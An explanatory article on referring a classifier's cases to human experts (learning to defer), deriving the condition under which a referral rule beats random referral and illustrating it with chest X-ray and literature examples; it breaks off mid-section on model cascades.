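# When referring an AI classifier's cases to human experts beats referring them at random

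## Sharing cases between a classifier and a human expert

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Where errors have serious consequences, an organisation may let the classifier answer some cases and refer the rest to a human expert, whose answer is final. Most of the technical literature calls this referral "deferral". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, cite Facebook and other online platforms, where an algorithm filters the inappropriate posts that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest. They suggest dividing the work the same way for chest X-rays, as a step short of full automation.

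Suppose a hospital has a chest X-ray classifier, 1,000 new images, and one radiologist with time to read 200 of them. A referral rule is any procedure that chooses which images the radiologist reads, using the information the computer has about each image before the radiologist looks at it. A common rule uses a confidence score, a number the classifier assigns to each case that should be higher when its answer is more likely to be right. The rule refers the 200 images with the lowest scores. Choosing 200 images at random would take no more of the radiologist's time, so the rule is only worth using if it leaves fewer errors than random selection would.

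### Terms

The features of a case, x, are everything about it that the classifier can use. The model error probability m(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong on a case with features x, and the expert error probability h(x) is the probability that the expert is wrong on such a case. The expert may also know things that x leaves out, such as a patient's medical history, so h(x) is an average over cases that have the same features but differ in those other ways. The case advantage is the difference m(x) − h(x). For example, if a classifier errs on 30% of images with certain features and a radiologist errs on 10%, referring 100 of these images to the radiologist avoids 20 errors on average. The case advantage can also be negative, in which case referral adds errors on average.

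The variable D is 1 if the rule refers a case and 0 if the classifier answers it. The referral rate d is the share of cases that go to the expert, and the coverage c = 1 − d is the share that the classifier keeps. In the hospital, d is 0.2 and c is 0.8.

The expectation of a quantity, written E[…], is its average over all the cases that might arrive, with common kinds of case counting for more than rare ones. So E[D] is simply d, and E[m(x)] is the classifier's overall error rate. Two different error rates can then describe the shared arrangement:

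- System risk = E[(1 − D)·m(x) + D·h(x)]. This is the error rate of classifier and expert together, counting whichever of them answered.
- Selective risk = E[(1 − D)·m(x)] / c. This is the classifier's error rate on only the cases it answers.

The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Suppose the patients in the 1,000 images are 60 years old on average, and the 200 whose images go to the radiologist are 70 on average. D times age then averages 0.2 × 70 = 14, while the product of the averages is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the covariance is 2. It is positive because the rule tends to refer older patients. It would be negative if the rule tended to refer younger ones, and zero under a lottery, apart from chance variation. The covariance of D and the case advantage is exactly the number of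 errors per case that the rule saves over a lottery.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

The practice of letting a machine withhold an answer developed in optical character recognition. C. K. Chow published the best rule for it in 1957, and Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derived the tradeoff between the rule's error rate and its reject rate. The machine computes the probability of each class given its measurements. If the largest probability is below 1 − t, where t is a chosen threshold, the machine rejects the pattern and leaves it for rescanning or manual inspection. When the probabilities are exact, this means rejecting every case with m(x) above t, and no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejects. If a correct answer carries no loss, the best t is the loss from a reject divided by the loss from an error.

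Chow pointed out that rejecting cases usually prevents fewer errors than the number of cases rejected, because the machine would have classified some of them correctly. With two classes, the best guess is right at least half the time, so the machine would have been right on at least half of the rejected cases. One of the 1970 examples has two equally common classes and a single measurement, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first class and between 0.5 and 2.5 in the second. The overlap contains 37.5% of all cases. There the first class is twice as likely as the second, so the best guess is wrong a third of the time. A machine that classifies every case therefore errs on 12.5% of them, and rejecting the overlap removes all of these errors.

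That is a selective risk of zero. But if an inspector receives the rejects and has only the same measurement to go on, even the best guess will be wrong for a third of them, and the system risk will still be 12.5%.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) defined the terms the field still uses. Their selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier and a selection function that gives the probability of accepting each case. Coverage is the average of the selection function, and risk is the average loss on the accepted cases. Lower coverage usually means lower risk, and they called the curve relating the two the risk-coverage trade-off. Random referral also fits their definition, with a selection function that has the same value for every case. The risk then equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. *Selective Time Series Forecasting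 via Metalearning* (2026) uses essentially the same definitions of coverage and risk.

The hospital's version of the problem fixes the coverage in advance and asks for the lowest selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states this problem formally and solves it. The classifier keeps the cases with the smallest m(x), with ties at the cut-off settled at random if necessary. The paper also proves that Chow's version, which sets a penalty for each reject, leads to the same kind of strategy. To minimize selective risk on the 1,000 images, the hospital would therefore refer the 200 on which the classifier is most likely to be wrong, regardless of the radiologist's abilities.

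This line of work is called selective prediction (or rejection learning), and it suits uses where a case can be left unanswered, which isn't possible in a hospital. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) made this objection and proposed learning to defer as the remedy. Rejection learning applies a fixed penalty to every case the classifier declines to decide. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the human decision-maker's actual loss on the case, so rejection learning is the special case where that loss is constant. The paper gives the example of a melanoma classifier that is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. Selective prediction would send those patients to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, they are better off with the uncertain classifier.

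When the loss simply counts errors, Mozannar and Sontag aim to minimise the system risk defined above. One of their tests closely resembles the hospital example. It used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest radiographs, and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy depended on whether the image showed support devices. To represent limited radiologist time, they sorted the test images by a score and moved the cutoff to vary coverage, the share of images the classifier answered, from none to all. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is closer to working conditions because its experts have limited capacity, so the downside of referring one more case depends on the current state of the system.

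### Why the comparison is with a lottery

Suppose the hospital's classifier would be wrong on 100 of the 1,000 images and the radiologist, given time to read them all, on 60. Now draw 200 images by lot. The classifier makes about 80 errors on the 800 it keeps and the radiologist about 12 on the 200, which comes to 92. In general the system risk under random referral is

(1 − d)·E[m(x)] + d·E[h(x)],

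or the classifier's error rate minus d times the average advantage, where the average advantage is the classifier's error rate minus the expert's. Here that is 10% − 0.2 × 4% = 9.2%. Eight errors have gone, and nobody has chosen anything. Any referral rule that is no better than chance will do as much, provided the expert is better on average than the classifier. A drop in errors compared with no referral is therefore no evidence that the rule picks its cases well.

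The table adds two versions of referral by low confidence. In both, the 200 images with the lowest scores contain 50 of the classifier's 100 errors. The versions differ in how well the radiologist does on those images. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Classifier's errors | Radiologist's errors | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100 | – | 100 |
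| Random referral of 200 | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Low-confidence referral, radiologist reads these images fairly well | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Low-confidence referral, radiologist struggles with the same images | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Radiologist alone | – | 60 | 60 |

In both low-confidence rows, the selective risk is 50 errors in 800, or 6.25%, well below the classifier's 10% over all the images. Total errors are also below 100 in both rows. The gain over random, G, is the system risk under random referral minus the system risk under the rule. G is 2.2 percentage points when the radiologist reads the low-confidence images fairly well, but −0.3 when the radiologist struggles with them, so in that case the hospital would have done better to refer images at random.

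Random referral has to refer the same share of cases as the rule it is compared with. Otherwise a rule could look good merely by sending more work to a good expert. In an experiment on house prices in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the referral method sent 91% of cases to the expert when only one was available. At that rate, a comparison with the model alone would mostly measure the expert's accuracy and wouldn't test whether the method chose the right cases to refer. The experiment also included random referral at the method's own rate, and the method had the lower error.

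*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) draws the baseline for random referral as a straight line from the model's accuracy at 0% referral to the expert's at 100%. The "expert" in its experiments is a second neural network, not a person. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the line implies that the model alone gets about 60.6% right. Referring half the photographs by low confidence raised accuracy to 68.17%, about 7.5 points above the model alone. Referring half at random gives 64.27%, so random referral would have produced nearly half of the improvement, and choosing which cases to refer added the other 3.9 points.

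A straight line is correct only if the expert handles a given case equally well whatever other cases are referred. This is a safe assumption for a neural network, but it may not hold for a tired radiologist reading 200 difficult images in a row.

### Beating the lottery, the model and the expert

A referral rule can be compared with random referral, and the combined system can be compared with the classifier alone or the expert alone. These comparisons can give different answers and inform different decisions, though people often treat them as one question. A hospital deciding whether to bring in a radiologist at all needs the comparison with the classifier alone. If it is deciding whether to bring in the classifier, it needs the comparison with the radiologist alone, assuming it could pay for the radiologist's hours. Only the comparison with random referral shows whether the rule is making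 good use of the 200 readings.

The risk under random referral always lies between the model's risk and the expert's. When the expert is better on average, a rule that beats random referral must also beat the model working alone, but a rule that beats the model may still do worse than random referral, as it does when the radiologist struggles. When the expert is worse on average, a rule that beats the model must also beat random referral, but a rule that beats the expert working alone may not.

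Soen and colleagues report a case of this reversed kind. The task was to sort images of skin lesions into seven classes. They trained the expert network on all the available images of melanoma and moles but on only a fifth of those from the other classes, which made it a specialist and, overall, the weaker of the two networks. Their random line puts the model alone at about 76.0% correct and the expert alone at about 72.4%. At a referral rate of 20%:

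- Random referral scored 75.24%.
- A rule that they trained with a "two-stage" loss scored 74.38%. That is better than the expert alone, and worse than both the model alone and the lottery.
- A rule that they trained to predict the difference in correctness between the two networks scored 76.50%, ahead of the lottery, the model and the expert.

The last result shows that an expert who is worse on average than the model can still be worth consulting, if the rule refers the right cases. The rule beat the model alone by only about half a point, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points over eleven runs, and beat random referral by more than a full point.

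Some studies compare the combined system with the model alone and the expert alone, rather than with random referral. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) tested a system that refers cases to several experts according to how many answers the model cannot rule out. Over a range of intermediate settings, the system was more accurate than both the model alone and the best single expert. Beating both is a stricter test than beating random referral, because assigning cases at random among the model and the experts can be no more accurate on average than the best of them.

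## The covariance condition and its proof

In the hospital example, the same low-confidence rule did better than the lottery with one radiologist and worse with the other. The algebra below explains both results and gives the condition for any other rule to beat the lottery. In it, m and h stand for m(x) and h(x), and A stands for the case advantage, m − h.

### The derivation

Grouping the terms of the system risk that contain D gives

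System risk = E[(1 − D)·m + D·h] = E[m] − E[D·A].

The loss is the classifier's error rate on every case, minus the case advantage of each case that goes to the expert. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) break down the loss the same way in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, where they divide medical images between an algorithm and doctors.

Under a lottery D is independent of A, so E[D·A] is simply d·E[A], and the earlier formula for random referral follows:

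Risk under random referral = E[m] − d·E[A].

The average result is the same whether the hospital draws exactly 200 images out of 1,000 or tosses a weighted coin for each one, because every image has a 20% chance either way.

The gain over random, G, is the second risk minus the first:

G = E[D·A] − d·E[A] = Cov(D, A) = Cov(D, m) − Cov(D, h).

The middle step uses only the definition of covariance and the fact that d is the average of D. So the rule beats the lottery exactly when referral and case advantage have a positive covariance.

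There is a third way to write G that is easier to picture. Let A₁ be the mean case advantage among the referred cases and A₀ the mean among the kept ones. Then E[D·A] = d·A₁, and the average advantage over all cases is d·A₁ + (1 − d)·A₀. Substituting both gives

G = d(1 − d)·(A₁ − A₀).

The hospital's figures fit the condition. On the 200 low-confidence images, the classifier makes 50 errors and the radiologist who reads them fairly well makes 20, so A₁ = 30/200 = 0.15. On the other 800 images, the classifier makes 50 errors and this radiologist would make 40, so A₀ = 10/800 = 0.0125. G is therefore 0.16 × 0.1375 = 0.022, the 2.2 percentage points found earlier. The radiologist who struggles makes five fewer errors than the classifier on the referred images, so A₁ = 5/200 = 0.025, but would make 35 fewer on the others, so A₀ = 35/800, or about 0.044, and G = −0.003. Referring the low-confidence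 images to this radiologist does worse than referring images at random because the radiologist would prevent more errors per image on the others.

Statisticians who study medical treatment and marketing already knew this result. A treatment rule uses people's characteristics to decide who receives a treatment. In *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, Li and Imai (2024) compare such a rule with treating the same proportion of people at random, and state that the difference in average outcome equals the covariance between the rule and the individual treatment effect.

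*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) translates referral into causal terms. The treatment is sending a case to the expert, the outcome is whether the answer is correct, and the effect is the expert's correctness minus the model's. Among cases with the same features, the average effect is (1 − h) − (1 − m) = m − h. Since a referral rule can use only the features, its covariance with this average equals its covariance with the effects on individual cases.

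Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, use a closely related measure for rules that rank people by priority. It is the mean effect among the top-ranked share minus the mean effect over everyone. Multiplying that difference by d gives G. In the hospital with the better radiologist, the difference is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, and 0.2 × 0.11 is again 0.022.

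The derivation implies that errors shared by the model and the expert affect the gain only where they show up in features the rule can use. If the model and the expert are each wrong on 30% of a group of cases with identical features, G is the same whether they fail on the same cases or on entirely different ones, because a rule that uses only the features can't distinguish between those cases.

### The sign of the covariance

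With D = 1 for a referred case, a good rule has a positive covariance between D and the case advantage. Some of the literature codes the decision the other way round. In *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) the value 1 means that the system accepts the model's output and 0 means that it defers. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which describes a neural network with a built-in reject option, has a selection function that equals 0 when the model abstains. The variable in these papers corresponds to 1 − D, and

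Cov(1 − D, A) = −Cov(D, A),

so the same good rule now has a negative covariance. A source that wants error to be "negatively correlated" with the decision is coding the decision to let the model answer. One that wants a positive correlation is coding referral, as Palomba and colleagues do. Both describe a rule that sends the model's likely errors to the expert.

The choice of score can also reverse the sign of the correlation. A confidence score, for example, should correlate negatively with m. Raghu and colleagues rank cases by the human's loss minus the algorithm's, which is the negative of the case advantage, and give the cases with the largest values to the algorithm. Counting correct answers instead of errors reverses the sign again. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) want acceptance to correlate positively with correctness.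 The sign is positive because they score acceptance instead of referral and count correct answers instead of errors, and the two reversals cancel.

### The same algebra for selective risk

Selective risk needs only the model's part of the identity:

Selective risk = E[(1 − D)·m] / c = E[m] + Cov(1 − D, m) / c.

Since Cov(1 − D, m) = −Cov(D, m), selective risk is below the classifier's overall error rate exactly when referral and model error have positive covariance. In the hospital, Cov(D, m) is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.03, so selective risk is 0.10 − 0.03/0.8 = 6.25%, as found earlier.

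Survey statisticians use the same formula to describe bias. *Big data, big problems* (2021) recounts Meng's 2018 result that the gap between a sample's average and the population's is the product of three factors. They are the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity measured, the standard deviation of that quantity (how widely it varies), and the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the share sampled. For a classifier, the "sample" is the set of cases it keeps, so f is the coverage c, and the quantity is m. Survey statisticians want the correlation to be near zero so that respondents resemble everyone else, but the hospital wants it to be strongly negative so that the kept images are easier than average.

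Rabanser and Papernot define a selective classifier's ranking error as the accuracy it would have if it accepted the same share of cases in the best possible order, minus its actual accuracy on the cases it accepts. In the present notation, this is Cov(D, m) for the best order minus Cov(D, m) for the actual order, all divided by c. They argue that monotone calibration does little to reduce this error, because it adjusts confidence scores to match observed success rates without changing their order. At a fixed referral rate, such calibration cannot change G at all, because the 200 lowest scores still belong to the same 200 images and D stays the same.

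None of these quantities involves the expert. A low selective risk therefore establishes that Cov(D, m) is positive and leaves Cov(D, h) unknown.

### What the expert's accuracy changes

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of 800 easy cases and 40% of 200 hard cases. The model alone has an error rate of 0.12. A rule refers the 200 hard cases, so d = 0.2 and Cov(D, m) = 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.056. The table gives the results for three experts.

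| Expert's error rate | Risk with hard cases referred | Risk under random referral | G | Reduction from 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% on every case | 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| 20% on every case | 0.080 | 0.136 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 2% on easy cases, 30% on hard cases | 0.100 | 0.1112 | 0.0112 | 0.020 |

G does not depend on the expert's average advantage. It is 0.056 both for the expert who errs on 20% of cases and for the one who errs on 6%. Each reads 200 cases under the rule and 200 under the lottery. The weaker expert makes 28 more errors than the stronger one either way, so the difference between rule and lottery is the same for both. Raising h by a constant lowers A by that constant on every case, which leaves the covariance unchanged.

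It comes back when the comparison is with no referral at all:

Gain over no referral = E[D·A] = d × average advantage + G.

For the expert who errs on 20% of cases, the average advantage is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. Referring 20% of cases at random raises the error rate by 0.016. Choosing them well lowers it by 0.056 relative to random referral, leaving it 0.040 below that of the model alone. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, address the corresponding problem in medicine and note that if a treatment does harm on average, the best random rule is to treat nobody. Likewise, a rule that refers cases to a weaker expert is worth using only if its G exceeds the loss from random referral, here 0.016.

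Palomba and colleagues prove a version of this formula for measured accuracies. The combined system's accuracy minus the model's equals the share of cases referred times the mean effect on those cases. We can separate the two parts of the gain using their published figures. On a hate-speech dataset, the mean effect when the human answered everything was about 0.019, which is the average advantage. When the system aimed to keep 90% of cases for the model, the mean effect on the referred cases was about 0.295. Referring a tenth of the cases therefore raised accuracy by about 2.95 percentage points. Referring the same share at random would have raised it by only 0.19 points, so G was about 2.8 points.

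Palomba and colleagues test whether the mean effect on referred cases differs from zero, which is the right test of whether those cases were better off with the human. To beat random referral, however, the mean effect must exceed the average advantage, which can be above or below zero. It was below zero on their Galaxy Zoo data, a set of galaxy images on which the model was more accurate than the human. At target coverages of 80% and 90%, the estimated effects were 0.068 and 0.096. Neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so the evidence that referral improved on the model alone is weak. But because the average advantage was negative, the estimates suggest a larger gain over random referral than over the model alone.

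Because the average advantage cancels, G is a poor way to rank rules that refer different numbers of cases. In the earlier hospital example, the classifier would make 100 errors and the radiologist 60. Suppose one rule refers 200 images and leaves 90 errors, two fewer than a lottery referring the same number. Another refers 800 images and leaves 70 errors, two more than the matching lottery. The second rule has a negative G but leaves 20 fewer errors than the first, because the more accurate radiologist reads 600 more images. Imai and Li show the same reversal with treatment rules that treat 20% and 80% of people, and they recommend comparing rules under the same budget.

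### How quickly the expert's errors rise with the model's

The third expert in the table has an average error rate of 7.6%, not far above the 6% of the expert in the first row. Yet G falls from 0.056 to 0.0112, because this expert finds the same cases hard as the model does. The simplest description of such an expert is a straight line,

h = α + β·m,

where α sets the general level of the expert's errors and the slope β sets how quickly they rise as the model's rise. The constant α has no covariance with anything, so Cov(D, h) = β·Cov(D, m) and

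G = (1 − β)·Cov(D, m).

For the third expert, the slope is (0.30 − 0.02)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 0.8, so four-fifths of the possible gain disappears, leaving 0.2 × 0.056 = 0.0112.

Suppose Cov(D, m) is positive, so the rule finds cases on which the model tends to err. If β is 0, the expert is equally reliable on every case and G equals Cov(D, m). *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) treats this case for pairs of models, in which the first model passes some inputs to a second that takes more compute. When the second model has a constant error probability, only the first model's error matters for choosing the inputs. If β is between 0 and 1, the gain is smaller. If β is 1, there is no gain, because the expert is better or worse than the model by the same amount on every case. If β is above 1, referring the model's hard cases does worse than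 the lottery. If β is negative, the expert tends to do better on the cases the model finds harder, and G is larger than Cov(D, m).

Slopes can be near 1 even when the expert is not at fault. If the recorded labels on some cases are random, for instance, no one can predict them. Jitkrittum and colleagues discuss this kind of label noise and point out that both models do no better than chance on such inputs. A rule that uses only the first model's confidence will tend to pass them to the second model, which can't improve the result.

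The formula doesn't require an expert's error rates to follow a straight line, and few real experts' will do so exactly. Let b be the difference in the expert's error rate between referred and kept cases, divided by the same difference for the model. Whenever the model's difference isn't zero, G = (1 − b)·Cov(D, m) holds exactly. In the hospital, the classifier errs on 25% of the referred images and 6.25% of the others, a difference of 18.75 points. The better radiologist errs on 10% and 5%, so b is 5/18.75, or about 0.27. The one who struggles errs on 22.5% and about 1.9%, which gives b = 1.1 and the small negative G. The formula is therefore also a useful check when a hospital has the radiologist's recorded answers on both groups of images.

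### An expert who is better on every case

A rule can lose to the lottery even when it finds the model's hardest cases perfectly and the expert beats the model on every one of them. Suppose the cases fall into two equal halves:

- On the easy half, the model errs on 10% of cases and the expert on none.
- On the hard half, the model errs on 30% and the expert on 28%.

The expert has time for half the cases, and the rule refers the hard half. The system risk is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.19. Random referral would give a risk of 0.17, halfway between the model's overall error rate of 0.20 and the expert's of 0.14, so the rule does worse by 0.02. Referring the easy half would have been better, with a risk of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15.

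Here A is 0.02 on the referred cases and 0.10 on the kept ones, so G = 0.25 × (0.02 − 0.10) = −0.02. The slope β is 0.28/0.20 = 1.4. Developers who looked only at the model would think the rule works very well, because it halves the error rate on the cases the model answers, from 20% to 10%. They would also find that the system beats the model alone by 0.01. But the expert prevents only one error per 50 cases in the referred half, and would prevent one per 10 in the kept half.

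Yadlowsky and colleagues describe the same difficulty in medicine. Doctors often prioritize the patients at highest risk, partly because there is usually far more data for predicting risk than for estimating who will benefit. This works where risk and benefit rise together, as they may for preventive treatment. But some patients may be too sick to benefit. In radiology, the equivalent would be images too blurred for anyone to read, which a low-confidence rule might well refer first. A rule should order cases by m − h, which may give a different order from m alone.

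### The largest possible gain

A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so a covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. D takes only the values 0 and 1, and its standard deviation is √(d(1 − d)). Therefore

|G| ≤ √(d(1 − d)) × standard deviation of A.

The square root is 0.5 when the expert takes half the cases, 0.4 at 20%, 0.3 at 10% and about 0.1 at 1%. A rule that refers very few cases can therefore make only a small difference to the overall error rate, however well it chooses them. If the case advantage is the same for every case, its standard deviation is zero and every rule does exactly as well as the lottery. This is true even when the expert is excellent. If the radiologist were ten points better than the classifier on every image, the hospital would gain from each referral, but it wouldn't matter which images it referred.

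The two-group examples reach the limit exactly. For the expert who errs on 6% of cases, A is −0.01 on the easy cases and 0.34 on the hard ones. Its standard deviation is 0.14, so the limit is 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.056, which matches the table. In the last example, the rule that refers the hard half has a negative G equal in size to the limit. When A varies smoothly, even the best rule falls somewhat short of the limit. If A is spread evenly over some range and the expert takes half the cases, the best possible G is about 87% of the limit.

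Li and Imai give a version of the limit that uses the standard deviation of individual effects. This standard deviation is larger because it includes chance variation among cases with the same features, which no rule based on those features can exploit. For the expert who errs on 6%, if the model's errors and the expert's are independent within each group of cases, the individual version gives a limit of 0.161. That is nearly three times 0.056, the largest gain any rule can achieve when the features show only whether a case is easy or hard. Better features could increase the achievable gain by separating cases that now look alike.

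*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) derives the tighter version and applies it to a language model acting as a judge. For each of 5,000 prompts, the judge picked the best of four answers. Some of the prompts could instead go to a reference source that identifies the best answer. The gain from consulting that source is the quality of the best answer minus the quality of the judge's pick. The judge's scores explained only about 3% of the variance of this gain. The limit scales with the square root of this share, so for any rule based on the scores it is at most about 17% of what it would be if the gain on every prompt were known in advance.

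Landesberg also examined why the judge's confidence was a poor guide to referral. Confidence, measured as a margin between scores, had a correlation of 0.063 with being right, so it predicted errors slightly. The correlation between margin and gain was −0.033, which Landesberg treats as roughly zero. Errors with a wide margin tended to miss the best answer by slightly more, and this offset their lower frequency. The correlations are all small, so this explanation is tentative. It illustrates the difference between m and m − h, since a score can help predict error without helping to decide which cases to refer.

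### Losses other than a count of errors

The derivation also holds when m and h are the average losses of model and expert on cases with the same features, for any way of measuring loss. With squared error, the identity covers a system that predicts house prices. Changing the loss can also change whether a referral rule beats a lottery. Suppose two groups contain equal numbers of images, and the radiologist avoids ten false alarms per 100 images in the first and five missed cancers per 100 in the second. If every error counts the same, referring the first group beats a lottery, with G = 0.25 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.0125. If a missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms, the radiologist's advantages become 0.10 and 0.50, and the same rule has a G of −0.10.

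Raghu and colleagues consider a planner who gives an algorithm's errors λ times the weight of a human's, perhaps because an automated system's errors are harder to find and correct. The gain is then λ·Cov(D, m) − Cov(D, h). In the example of the two halves, Cov(D, m) is 0.05 and Cov(D, h) is 0.07, so referring the hard half beats the lottery only when λ exceeds 1.4. A fixed cost for each referral, such as the price of a radiologist's reading, doesn't change the gain, because the rule and the lottery refer the same number of cases.

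### The assumption about the expert

Because the derivation uses the same h for the rule and the lottery, it needs the assumption behind the straight line for random referral. It also needs the expert's error on a case not to depend on how the hospital chose that case. Li and Imai make the corresponding assumption for treatments, which they call "no interference between units", that one person's outcome does not depend on who else receives treatment.

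If the assumption fails, G gains a second term. Let h be the expert's error probability when the cases arrive by lottery, and h′ the probability when they arrive under the rule. Then

G = Cov(D, m − h) + E[D·(h − h′)].

The added term is the referral rate times the average improvement in the expert's work on the referred cases, and it is negative if the rule makes that work worse. Fatigue would make it worse, whereas a radiologist who learns that the classifier was unsure might read more carefully. For the expert in the table who errs on 30% of hard cases, G is 0.0112. If the rule raised that error rate to 35.6%, the added term would cancel G, since 0.2 × 0.056 is also 0.0112. The expert who errs on 6% of cases, whether hard or not, would have to err on 34% of the hard cases under the rule before the lottery did as well.

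The identity still holds under some changes in the expert's performance. Raghu and colleagues consider a fixed budget of human effort shared evenly among the referred cases, so a hospital that refers fewer images can give each one more time or a second reader. The expert's error probability then depends on the referral rate, and risk under random referral is no longer linear in that rate. But at any given rate, the rule and random referral send the expert the same number of images, and each image gets the same effort. The identity therefore holds at that rate, with h measured at that level of effort.

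## Which cases should go to the expert

### Ranking by case advantage

At a fixed referral rate, the rule with the largest G refers the cases with the largest case advantage, m(x) − h(x). Suppose one of the radiologist's 200 images has an advantage of 0.05, while one of the 800 images kept by the classifier has an advantage of 0.15. Swapping them keeps the referral rate the same and avoids 0.10 more errors on average, so the original 200 weren't the best choice. The best choice leaves no such swap to make, so every referred image has at least as large an advantage as every kept one.

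The argument works for any distribution of cases. Let t be the cut-off that leaves a share d of cases above it, with a lottery settling ties. Let D* be the decision of the ranking rule and D the decision of any other rule with the same referral rate. Where only D* refers a case, A is at least t, and where only D refers it, A is at most t. So (D* − D)·(A − t) is never negative, and

E[D*·A] − E[D·A] ≥ t·(E[D*] − E[D]) = 0.

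The other term in G, d·E[A], is the same for both rules, so D* has the larger G or ties.

In the earlier example of an expert who is better on every case, the expert's error rate is lower than the classifier's by 0.10 on the easy half and 0.02 on the hard half. With 1,000 cases, referring the hard half leaves 190 errors. Referring an easy case instead of a hard one removes 0.08 errors on average. After 250 such swaps, the expert has the same mix of cases as under random referral, and 170 errors remain. After all 500, the expert has the easy half and 150 errors remain, the fewest possible at this referral rate.

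Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a version of this result for a budget that allows the expert at most a share b of the cases. Their rule also refers cases above a cut-off in expected model loss minus expected human loss, but the cut-off can't fall below zero, so the expert never receives a case on which the model is expected to do better. This limit matters when the expert is weak. For example, the expert who errs on 20% of every kind of case might work with the model that errs on 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. The expert's advantage is then 0.20 on the hard cases, which are a fifth of the total, and −0.15 on the rest. With a budget of 30%, the best plan refers only the hard 20% of cases and has a system risk of 0.080. Referring the full 30% would raise the risk to 0.095.

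When many cases have identical features, referring those with the highest advantage first can be a poor choice if the rule must refer all cases of a kind or none. Suppose the radiologist can read 20% of the images. One kind of image makes up 12% of the total and has an advantage of 0.30, two other kinds make up 10% each and have an advantage of 0.28, and the remaining images have none. Referring the top kind leaves too little room for either of the others and avoids 36 errors per 1,000 images, while referring the other two kinds avoids 56. If the rule may refer a random selection of images within a kind, it can refer all of the top kind and fill the remaining 8% from the other two, which avoids 58.4.

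Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove that finding the best all-or-nothing rule under a referral budget is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. The difficulty resembles packing a knapsack with indivisible objects. It disappears if the rule may refer a case with some probability, and the problem then takes the form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. By that lemma, the test that detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms also uses a cut-off.

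### When the model's uncertainty gives the same ranking

A confidence score can at best order cases by m. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that referral by m is optimal at every referral rate if m and m − h put all cases in the same order. This requires that two cases with the same m also have the same h, and that when m rises from one case to another, h rises by less or not at all. The condition holds for any expert whose errors follow the line h = α + β·m with a slope β below 1.

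The best possible ranking can therefore still give only a small gain. With the expert whose slope was 0.8, referring the hardest fifth of cases gave a G of only 0.0112, but no other fifth would have given more. With a slope above 1, the best cases to refer are the ones that are easiest for the model. If the hospital only ever uses one referral rate, the two rankings need only agree on which cases lie above the cut-off.

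Confidence also fails to identify which cases to refer when the expert's error rate varies among cases with the same classifier confidence. If the classifier errs on 30% of each of two kinds of image, and the radiologist errs on 5% of the first kind and 35% of the second, the advantage of referral is 0.25 for the first and −0.05 for the second. Even a perfect estimate of m, the classifier's error probability, gives both kinds the same score.

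The simplest expert who meets the condition has a constant error probability. This is the special case in which learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection, and Madras and colleagues prove it by comparing what the two methods minimize. In the present notation, rejection learning minimizes

E[(1 − D)·m + D·r],

where r is a fixed penalty for each rejected case. Learning to defer, with a charge s for each use of the expert, minimizes

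E[(1 − D)·m + D·(h + s)].

If h equals a constant α, setting s = r − α makes the two expressions identical. For example, if a radiologist errs on 6% of every kind of image and each reading carries a charge equivalent to 0.04 errors, the matching rejection penalty is 0.10. Either way, the best rule is to refer every image with m above 0.10.

Madras and colleagues state the theorem for an expert whose loss is the same on every case. If the loss counts errors, only an expert who is always right or always wrong meets this condition. But for a rule that uses only the features, the expert matters only through h(x), so the theorem still holds if h(x) is constant.

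### Cascades of two models

In the cascades described earlier, which pair two models, the second model needs more compute and takes the expert's place. Researchers can run it on every input, so they can measure all its errors. Jitkrittum and colleagues add a penalty c for each use of the second model and show that the best rule is to use that model exactly when m − h > c. Raising c lowers the referral rate, so c serves the same purpose as the cut-off t.

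They also derive the regret of any other rule, meaning its extra loss compared with the best one:

Regret = E[|m − h − c|, counted only where the rule and the best rule disagree].

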